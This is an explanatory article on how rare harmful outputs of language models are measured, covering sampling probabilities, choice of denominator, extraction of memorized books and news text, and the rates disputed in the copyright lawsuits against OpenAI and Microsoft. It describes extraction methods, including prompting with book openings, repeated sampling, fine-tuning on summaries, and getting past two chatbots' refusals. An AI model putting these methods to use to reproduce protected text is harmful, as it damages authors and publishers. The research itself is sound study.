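# How rare is rare enough? Measuring and judging low-frequency harmful outputs of AI models

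## What does it mean to call a harmful output rare?

Low-frequency harmful outputs are responses from an AI model that do harm, or help someone else do it, but occur only once in many thousands or millions of uses. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may explain it another time, and one that normally summarizes the news may reproduce a newspaper's paragraph word for word. Developers test for such failures before release, but with far fewer queries than users will send, so they can miss failures that users then encounter every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily use of deployed models at billions.

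A harmful output is rare if it occurs at a low rate. Calculating that rate requires a rule for what counts as a case, a count of the cases, and a total to divide the count by. People who disagree about whether an output is rare are often just defining the rate differently.

### Outputs as random draws

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure then picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy sampling always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer every time. Many products instead pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while setting it near zero amounts to greedy sampling.

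The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes in those probabilities can change it greatly. Suppose a model gives each of the next 50 tokens of some article a probability of 0.99. It will produce all 50 in order about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about 0.5% of the time, and at 0.5 per token, less than once in a quadrillion tries. So the same model, given the same prompt, can produce one harmful output among a thousand harmless ones.

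Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a case where the result depends on the sampling procedure. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy sampling, which always picks the most probable token, got 36 tokens right, then diverged from the text because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Drawing at random from the 40 most probable tokens sometimes picks the correct one at that point, and the rest of the passage is then very likely to follow. This method had a 16.2% chance of producing the full passage on any one try.

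Much the same happens with harmful requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 such requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

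### Why copied text makes a good test case

Models sometimes reproduce their training text, and three terms describe different aspects of this. Memorization means that a model has encoded a specific training text well enough to generate it again. Extraction means getting a model to output memorized text, usually by prompting it for that purpose. Regurgitation, a term used in the lawsuits, means an output that repeats training text verbatim or nearly so, whatever the user intended. A court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in litigation against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly describes memorization as a model's ability to reproduce substantial portions of its training material when given "the right prompt".

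Memorization is a property of the model, whether or not anyone is using it, while regurgitation is the event of the model outputting a memorized text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that an output that copies a training text shows that the model had memorized it, but that a model may have memorized a great deal that it seldom or never outputs. The paper's admittedly imperfect comparison is Google Books, which holds complete scans but shows readers only snippets. A low rate of regurgitation is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized little. It may reflect filters, refusals, or users who have no interest in old news stories.

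Copied text suits a study of rare outputs because a computer can check a suspected case against the original. It can test whether two passages share 50 consecutive words, whereas judging whether a medical answer is dangerous or a reply too flattering is partly a matter of opinion. The matching rule is explicit, so the other side in a dispute can challenge it, but someone still has to choose it, and that choice can affect the count more than anything else. Microsoft, a co-defendant of OpenAI, found 59,545 conversations among 8.2 million with its Copilot chatbot that shared at least 16 words with the suing publishers' news text, but only 24 responses that met a stricter test (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*).

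Copyright lawsuits have also made an unusual amount of material public. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other publishers have brought similar cases. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times and both companies asked in September 2026 for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court gives when no material fact is genuinely in dispute. The briefs contain definitions, samples and competing rates that AI companies seldom publish, but they are advocacy, so each figure is one party's claim.

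### The same events under different denominators

The denominator of a rate is the unit that harmful cases are counted against, such as users or conversations, and the rate can depend heavily on which unit is chosen. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1 million users in one week, who hold 10 million conversations and receive 50 million outputs. Twenty of the outputs regurgitate news articles. These outputs occur in ten conversations held by five users, and they copy text from four of the 1,000 articles that a publisher has sued over.

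| Denominator | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 20 | 50 million | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Conversations | 10 | 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Users | 5 | 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Works in the lawsuit | 4 | 1,000 | 1 in 250 |

All four rates are correct, and the largest is 10,000 times the smallest. They also change in different ways. Suppose the company attracts another million users who ask only for recipes and use the chatbot as much as everyone else. The chatbot copies exactly as much as before, so the rate per work does not change, but the first three rates fall by half. Over a year of steady use, the rates per output and per conversation stay about level, while the share of works that the chatbot has copied at least once can only rise.

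Real figures show a milder version of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week but in only 0.01% of messages. The share of users is higher because a person who sends a hundred messages counts as affected if even one of them shows the signs. These figures describe what users wrote, not what the model answered, but the same arithmetic applies to model outputs.

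The right denominator depends on the purpose. Someone wondering whether the next answer will contain plagiarized text wants the rate per output. The publishers have reason to count works. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), and argue that statutory damages apply per article, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

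### Ordinary use and deliberate tests

The natural usage rate is the share of real users' conversations or outputs in which the harmful output occurs. The elicited rate is the share of deliberately designed test prompts that produce it. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives figures of both kinds. OpenAI's expert counted 24 verbatim regurgitations in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the memorandum also reports the results of prompts that experts on both sides wrote to provoke copying.

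If we sort users' prompts into types, the natural usage rate is the sum, over all types, of how common each type is multiplied by how often it leads to the harmful output. Suppose one conversation in 10 million opens with a pasted paragraph from a news article, and the model continues the article verbatim in 10% of those conversations. This type of prompt adds one case in 100 million conversations to the natural usage rate. A tester who uses only pasted paragraphs will report an elicited rate of 10%. Both rates can be correct, but converting one to the other requires knowing how common such prompts are, which usually only the company can find out.

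An elicited rate, unlike a natural usage rate, rises when the tester uses harder prompts or makes more attempts per prompt. The jump from 1.6% to 74.0% came from the same 313 requests. Developers often want hard prompts because a test that the model always passes doesn't show them what to improve. OpenAI selects its mental health test cases for a high likelihood of bad responses and warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Tests can also underestimate the natural usage rate if they leave out an unusual kind of request that thousands of users send but no tester thought of.

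### From a rate to a number of cases

Two formulas turn a rate into something easier to picture. The expected number of cases equals the rate times the volume:

expected cases = p × n

If p is the probability of a harmful output on one try and n is the number of tries, the expected number of harmful outputs is np. When p is one in a million and each conversation counts as one try, the expected number is one over a million conversations and 1,000 over a billion.

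One expected case does not mean that a case is certain. The chance of a harmless result on a single try is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of n harmless results in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one harmful output:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 0.1% in a thousand tries, 63% in a million and 95% in three million. This chance is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful outputs, p × n, because the two are nearly equal when p × n is far below one. Angell and colleagues confuse them in a footnote, where they set the chance of at least one harmful output in a million queries roughly equal to one, which is the expected count, instead of 63%.

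Hayes and colleagues use the second formula to measure extraction and solve it for the number of attempts. To have a chance q of seeing the text at least once, a user needs at least log(1 − q) / log(1 − p) attempts. The passage with a 16.2% chance per attempt takes about six attempts to appear on average. Six attempts succeed about 65% of the time, and a 95% chance requires 17. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same inequality to models that generate text by a different process, because it doesn't depend on how the model arrives at p.

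The formula also applies to a grader's mistakes. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 answers to a single request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. False alarms could account for some of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but probably not most of it. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, and even if all of those were mistakes, its error rate on that model's answers would be about one in 50,000.

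Independence is a strong assumption. Imagine 1,000 prompts, one of which always produces a harmful output while the other 999 never do. The average rate is one in a thousand. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times might use the formula and expect a 63% chance of seeing the problem. The real chance is 0.1%, because every run gives the same result as the first. Jones and colleagues account for such differences between prompts by estimating a separate probability for each query, which they call its elicitation probability. They then multiply the individual chances of a harmless result instead of raising one average to a power.

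Real use has other sources of dependence. A user who gets one paragraph of an article may ask for the next, a prompt that defeats the safeguards may spread online within hours, and a model update changes the probabilities for everybody at once. This dependence doesn't change the expected count, provided that p is the true average over the tries in question, but it can change when the cases occur. The thousand cases in a billion conversations may be spread out over time or fall mostly in one week.

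### Rate, certainty and acceptability

Calling a harmful output rare raises three separate questions: how often it occurs, how certain the estimate is, and whether that rate is acceptable. People often answer one of them when the dispute is about another. Suppose none of 1,000 independent test outputs is harmful. The observed rate is zero, but a model with a true rate of one in a thousand would produce the same result 37% of the time. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the count. Even a developer who knew the true rate exactly would still have to decide whether it was low enough to release the model. Hayes and colleagues refuse to name a tolerable level of extraction because a risk one might accept for generic phrases may be intolerable for personal data.

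The newspaper litigation involves all of this. OpenAI made a claim about the rate in 2024 when it called regurgitation "a rare bug." In a motion for sanctions, the publishers suing OpenAI quote that phrase and allege that the company deleted billions of conversations and substituted millions of others in the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). This allegation challenges the reliability of the count. No count can settle by itself whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. That is a legal judgment, and the court had not ruled on it by 2 November 2026.

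## How do researchers measure memorization, and why do their numbers differ?

Researchers can't search a model's weights, the numbers it consists of, for a sentence as they would search a file, so they usually test whether it has memorized a text by trying to make it write that text. Their results are therefore various kinds of elicited rates, since they come from prompts designed only to draw out training data. Published figures range from less than a millionth of one percent of a training set to 96% of a novel. The models differ, but much of this range comes from how researchers build their prompts and what they count as a copy.

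### Counting exact matches

In the original study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with short strings from public web pages and used Google to check whether the output already existed online. They identified about 600 memorized examples from a training set of 40 gigabytes. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) puts this at 0.00000015% of the data, while *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) puts it at about 0.00001%, nearly 70 times as much. Both figures are lower bounds on memorization, because the study counted an example only if the model happened to produce it and a person then recognized it.

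Carlini, Lee and colleagues started from the training data instead. Their test has four steps:

1. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens.
2. Give the model the prefix.
3. Let it continue with greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens match the suffix exactly.

Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Researchers call this discoverable extraction.

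Testing all of the Pile, the study's 800-gigabyte text collection, would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so the researchers used samples. They drew one at random. For another, they chose passages that occur many times in the data and gave some of them long prefixes, because a random sample would have contained too few such cases to show a trend.

In this second sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of text reproduced by 19 percentage points. A larger model might simply guess better, so the researchers gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model that had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of them correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the Pile completed 40%.

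The model was also more likely to complete passages that occurred more often in the training data. The researchers also compared a model trained on another collection with one trained on the same collection after duplicates were removed. Among passages repeated fewer than 35 times, the first model reproduced 3.6% and the second 1.2%.

The result also depended on the length of the prefix. The largest Pile model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Some memorized text comes out only when the prompt contains much of the text that precedes it.

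These percentages come from a sample full of duplicates, so they don't represent the Pile as a whole. In the random sample, the same model reproduced the end of a 1,000-token passage only 7% of the time. GPT-2, which wasn't trained on the Pile, did so 2% of the time. The researchers cautiously concluded that their largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile.

Even 1% is far more than Carlini's team had found in GPT-2. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* concludes that the earlier attacks had worked much better than their results suggested. Outsiders had been extracting plenty of training text but could not recognize it, because they had nothing complete to check it against. The other explanation the paper considers is that prompts from the training data bring back far more text than an outsider without that data could obtain.

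### From one answer to a probability

The greedy test gives a plain yes or no, but chatbot users often get randomly sampled answers and can ask again. Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate how probable the exact suffix is. For a passage of 100 tokens, x₁ to x₁₀₀, split in the middle, the probability of getting the suffix on one try is

p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

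Each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the correct tokens before it. Nobody has to sample any text to calculate this. The researcher runs the complete passage through the model once and reads off the probability of each token. The researcher then chooses a number of tries, n, and a required chance of success, q. The passage counts as extracted if

1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ q

The greedy test can miss a passage that a model has a substantial chance of reproducing when it samples. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a text that differs slightly from Fitzgerald's, so the exact-match test scores the passage as zero. When the model samples from the 40 most probable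 tokens at each step, it has a 14.77% chance of writing that slightly different text and a 14.31% chance of writing Fitzgerald's exact words.

With p = 0.1431, the passage appears about once in seven tries. Ten tries have a 79% chance of producing it at least once, and 20 tries have a 95% chance. So if we allow ten tries, the passage counts as extracted when we require at least a 50% chance, but not when we require 95%.

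Hayes and colleagues applied both tests to 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Under the greedy test, 1.3% of the emails were extractable. Under the probabilistic test with unlimited tries, 9.04% were, about seven times as many. For the larger Pythia 12B, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The probabilistic rate can also be lower than the greedy rate. For Pythia 2.8B, matching the greedy rate of 1.3% takes more than 17 tries per email if we require a 50% chance of success, and more than 169 if we require 99.9%. This is because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, whereas random sampling sometimes picks another. Developers often report greedy rates for new models, and Hayes and colleagues point out that these rates may overstate what a user would see in a few tries and understate what a persistent user could extract.

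The choice of test can change which of two models appears to memorize more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same dataset, but a lower probabilistic rate at every number of tries.

A model given unlimited tries might write almost anything, including emails that weren't in its training data. To check for this, the researchers also ran the test on emails from outside the training data. Even with 500,000 tries per email, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

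### How much of a book a model has memorized

All these rates average over passages from a large collection, whereas a copyright claim concerns a particular work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of 200 individual books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. The researchers drew 100 books at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta.

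They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, called the suffix. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 tests. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, equivalent to about 87% per token. A book's extraction coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted suffix.

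Text that a model has not memorized falls far below that threshold, even though the threshold looks generous. When the researchers ran the same procedure on a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

Most books in most models showed little or no memorization. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the highest results, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, but many had more than 10%, and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had 96.3%. Models of about the same size differed widely on the same book: coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers also tried stricter thresholds:

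| Model | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Longer prefixes increased measured memorization, as they had in the earlier work on the Pile. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

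High coverage doesn't mean that a user could extract a whole book, because each test supplies 50 tokens of the true text to get the next 50, and the user would need to have that text already. For *Harry Potter*, though, Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate the entire book from a short prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding only a chapter heading whenever it stopped. It produced almost the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

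### Books in production models

The models in that study only continue a text. Production models, which companies offer to the public, are chatbots that can refuse requests and have filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 with 13 books. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers had to get around the refusals.

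Companies rarely let outsiders see token probabilities, so Ahmed and colleagues measured memorization from the models' output. Their metric, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that appear in the output, in the right order, as part of long matching passages. They join matching stretches separated by only a few words, don't count the words in the gaps, and discard any passage with fewer than 100 matching words.

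For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Recall was 10% or less for most other combinations of book and model. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and none could continue even its opening.

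These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that yielded the most text. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of how much of the book it had memorized.

Percentages can also be misleading about how much text a model reproduced, because books differ in length. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of *Harry Potter*, or about 3,200 words, while Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

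### Fine-tuning and the length of a match

Production models may have memorized text that they don't output in normal use. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, looked for such text by fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. Then they gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each passage. After removing five-word phrases that were already in the summary, they counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a run of at least five words that also appeared in any of the outputs.

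Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's outputs covered 7.4% of a book on average, and no copied run exceeded 26 words. After the three models were fine-tuned on novels by Haruki Murakami, their outputs covered 48.5% of books by other authors on average and around 90% of a few. The longest copied run in a single output exceeded 460 words.

A. Feder Cooper, who led the study of the 200 books, accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figures. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that five-word matches are far too short to show extraction. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can easily be coincidences. A summary that supplies the names, the setting and the order of events makes coincidences even more likely, even if it shares no five-word phrase with the book.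 In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output contained a run of more than 20 words from the passage it was meant to expand.

Liu and colleagues' own breakdown shows how much depends on the five-word rule. They report what share of the covered words belonged to runs of each length. Multiplying those shares by the average coverage gives roughly the following:

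| Shortest run that counts | Fine-tuned on a different author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 48.5% of the book | 35.2% |
| 10 words | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| 20 words | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 50 words | 2.7% | 0.6% |

With a 50-word minimum, average coverage falls from almost half a book to less than 3%, though it stays much higher for some books. Runs of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a helpful summary can plausibly explain. So the study gives good evidence that fine-tuning can make models reproduce long memorized passages, but not that models have memorized half of the average book.

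The remaining dispute is about how many of the short matches are false alarms. Liu and colleagues found much less overlap when they compared their test books with unrelated books and with outputs written for those books, so coincidence alone probably doesn't explain most of the coverage. This comparison doesn't address the objection about summaries, because a summary of an unrelated book would not contain the right names and events. Cooper would have run the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained. Cooper also points to a test in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories. The model's outputs then covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. The researchers treated this as close to no extraction, although by their own measure it would mean the model had memorized about a fifth of the novel.

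In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the false alarms directly for another model, OLMo 2 32B. They tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones. It cannot have memorized the later ones, so predictable wording could account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. Requiring a 50-token match cut the rate for training passages to about a tenth, 0.74%, and removed nearly all the false alarms, with the rate for later passages falling to 0.04%.

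Computer code is so predictable that even long matches need such a baseline. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of the Python functions in one collection almost verbatim, but a reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that OLMo-3-32B completed and the reference model did not.

Researchers have not settled on one length. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports results for 16, 32 and 50 tokens. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 and questions whether an exact match of that length is a robust definition. The number of words in a given number of tokens also varies. Fifty tokens are about 37 words by Cooper's conversion, but they averaged 25 in the Pile, which includes computer code. Microsoft used a threshold of 16 words in its first screen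 of Copilot conversations, well below either figure.

### Near copies and repeated tries

An exact-match rule rejects a copy with a single changed word. In the *Gatsby* example, the greedy output failed for that reason, although most readers would call it a copy. If we accept small differences and add up the probabilities of the three most likely versions of the passage, the chance of getting a copy on a single try rises from 14.3% to at least 35.8%. A 95% chance of getting one then takes seven tries instead of 20.

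Near copies are harder to measure because there are so many of them. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two changed tokens, even with a small vocabulary of 32,000. In the near-verbatim study, Cooper and colleagues searched for the most probable continuations, kept those close enough to the original and added up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound because the search may miss some near copies. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, counting near copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

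The permitted number of tries can make a larger difference. In their comparison of training and later texts, Cooper and colleagues also calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would generate each passage of *The Da Vinci Code* and of a book by the same author published after the model's training. They removed the newer book's quotations from older sources and took the highest probability among its remaining passages as the limit of what a model can do without memorization. Passages above that limit covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

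But the limit is so low that a passage just above it would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing. Passages that would appear within 100,000 tries covered only 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% with near copies. Cooper and colleagues propose to call a passage extractably memorized only if it is more probable than comparable text from outside the training data and almost certain to appear within a realistic number of tries. By this definition, most of what Llama 3.1 70B has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* is not extractable. The 68.5% figure depends on how well a single newer book represents unmemorized prose.

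A count of tries also assumes random sampling. Beam search is a decoding method that follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. It can sometimes produce in one run a passage that random sampling would produce once in a thousand tries. Cooper and colleagues used it to generate *Harry Potter*. Anyone who downloads a model can use beam search, but Ahmed and colleagues could not use it through the companies' interfaces.

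### Which works to test, and whether to average them

Researchers testing whether a model can reproduce a whole book have good reason to choose famous ones. Liu and colleagues found that coverage rose with the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70). Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. Their results show that production models can reproduce long stretches of some books, but researchers can't use such a selection to estimate what share of all books is affected.

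A random sample can show that, but it may miss the worst cases. Suppose a model has memorized in full 20 out of 200,000 books. A random sample of 100 books would miss all 20 about 99% of the time.

Averages can hide the worst cases even when the sample includes them. In the study of the 200 books, Cooper and colleagues also tested passages drawn at random from all of Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of them, though it had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter*. Part of this gap comes from the units. The average counts passages, while the *Harry Potter* figure measures coverage, which counts a character if any of the roughly 20 overlapping suffixes containing it is extracted. But the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. Cooper and colleagues remark that AI companies often rely on such low averages when they call memorization a rare bug.

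The average and the worst case are not much use to a writer concerned with one particular book. Richard Kadrey and Ta-Nehisi Coates were both plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta. At a threshold of 1%, coverage of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.38%. The model had memorized 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, as measured by the same comparison with a newer book that was used for *The Da Vinci Code*.

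## How often does memorized text appear in ordinary use?

Most people ask chatbots for things like recipes or cover letters. They rarely paste in half a page of a novel to see what comes next, as researchers do when they test for memorization. To measure the natural usage rate, researchers need to search for copied text in the answers to ordinary users' requests, or at least to requests like theirs. Published results range from as much as 15% of the text that models write to one case in 50 million conversations, largely because the studies count different things.

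### Code suggestions and everyday writing

GitHub made an early measurement with its own employees, who tried GitHub Copilot in their daily work before its public launch in 2021. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In *A first look at rote learning in GitHub Copilot suggestions* (2021), Albert Ziegler of GitHub examined 453,780 Python suggestions the employees received. A program flagged every suggestion that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, so 60 words came to about six lines of typical code.

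The program flagged 473 suggestions, or 0.1% of the total. Ziegler read them and set aside repeats of the same case, repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and code that almost any programmer would write the same way. That left 41 cases, or one in 11,000 suggestions. Ziegler reported the result per user instead, as one case for every ten weeks in which someone used the tool (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks). A programmer may find that figure more alarming than one in 11,000, though both describe the same 41 cases.

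All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files of the training code, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot was most likely to quote when the programmer's file gave it little context. It once began an empty file with the text of a common software licence that appeared some 700,000 times in its training data. This fits the later finding by Carlini, Lee and colleagues that models are more likely to memorize repeated text. However, GitHub's employees may have used the tool differently from later customers, and the study covers only one early model and one programming language.

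Academic researchers seldom have access to a company's logs, so Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) imitated ordinary use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, they gave popular chatbots harmless writing tasks, such as a letter or a tutorial. They then looked for passages of at least 50 characters in the answers that also appeared in a large collection of Internet text. For some types of task, these passages made up to 15% of the chatbots' output. Human writers given the same tasks produced far less overlap, so common phrases can't account for all of the chatbots' overlap.

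Fifty characters are only eight or nine words, and many matches of that length are harmless. Most answers repeated modest amounts of existing text, but a few consisted largely of it, and in the worst cases the whole answer was already online. Instructions to the model could reduce the average overlap but didn't reliably prevent these extreme cases. A user's next answer will therefore probably contain less copied text than the 15% average, but it could contain far more.

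### Searching chatbot logs for particular works

The copyright lawsuits have since produced much larger measurements, based on what people really typed. These measurements are narrower, because the experts in the lawsuits search only for works that the plaintiffs own, whereas Aerni and colleagues counted a match with anything in their Internet collection.

Microsoft's counts for its Copilot chatbot (a different product from GitHub Copilot) show that 0.7% of conversations met the 16-word rule and 0.0003% met the stricter test, if we count each response as one conversation. The first figure overstates regurgitation because sixteen shared words may be a headline, a quotation from a politician or a sentence that the user pasted in. How much the second figure understates it depends on what the stricter test excluded.

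The ChatGPT figures come mainly from 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to hand over in discovery. The 24 verbatim regurgitations of news articles that OpenAI's expert found in them amount to a rate of 0.00012%. In its September 2026 brief against the publishers, OpenAI sets this beside the rates that the publishers' own experts found:

| Expert for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
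|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
| The New York Times and Daily News group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 50 million |

The first two rows are the most informative part of this table, because experts on opposite sides arrived at nearly the same figure. The lower rates may reflect smaller archives rather than safer behavior by ChatGPT, since each expert presumably looked for only one client's articles. The archives differ enormously in size. The Times alone asserts 6,030,928 of the 10.8 million works in the news cases, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A small outlet's articles will appear less often in the logs even if ChatGPT is just as likely to copy each one.

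The experts can't all have used the same denominator, either. One case in 20 million conversations is 0.000005%, so The Intercept's expert could not have found a rate of 0.000002% in that sample. The experts also searched a larger set of 108 million conversations, where two cases would give about that rate. Their first reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in that larger set, or one in 1.6 million conversations. OpenAI's expert judged that the source of the text would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68.

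The copied passages were short. The longest verbatim ones that OpenAI mentions have 29 and 43 words.

### The count for books

A group of authors, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R. R. Martin, is suing OpenAI in the same court. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in their cases describes a similar search for text from 212 of their books. The same 20 million conversations contained 95 million outputs, in which OpenAI's expert found 14 passages that were verbatim or near-verbatim copies. Twelve of the passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

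OpenAI does not say how long a passage had to be to qualify, but its expert counted shorter passages than academic researchers do. Twelve of the 14 fall short of the researchers' usual minimum of about 37 words. Applying that minimum would leave only two cases, or one in 10 million conversations.

OpenAI adds that no passage made up more than 0.017% of a book, which is hard to reconcile with the longest passage, at 122 words. That passage would be 0.017% of a book of about 718,000 words, but *A Game of Thrones*, a very long novel, has 305,507 by OpenAI's own count. The figure may be off by one decimal place, since 122 words would be 0.17% of an ordinary novel of about 72,000 words. Both percentages are small, but 0.017% may understate the largest share tenfold.

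The authors' expert used a different method on the larger set and found 31 cases in 108 million conversations, which OpenAI rounds to 0.00003%. That is more than twice as many cases as OpenAI's expert found, but less than half the rate. The two searches overlap, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

### Dividing the 14 cases by something else

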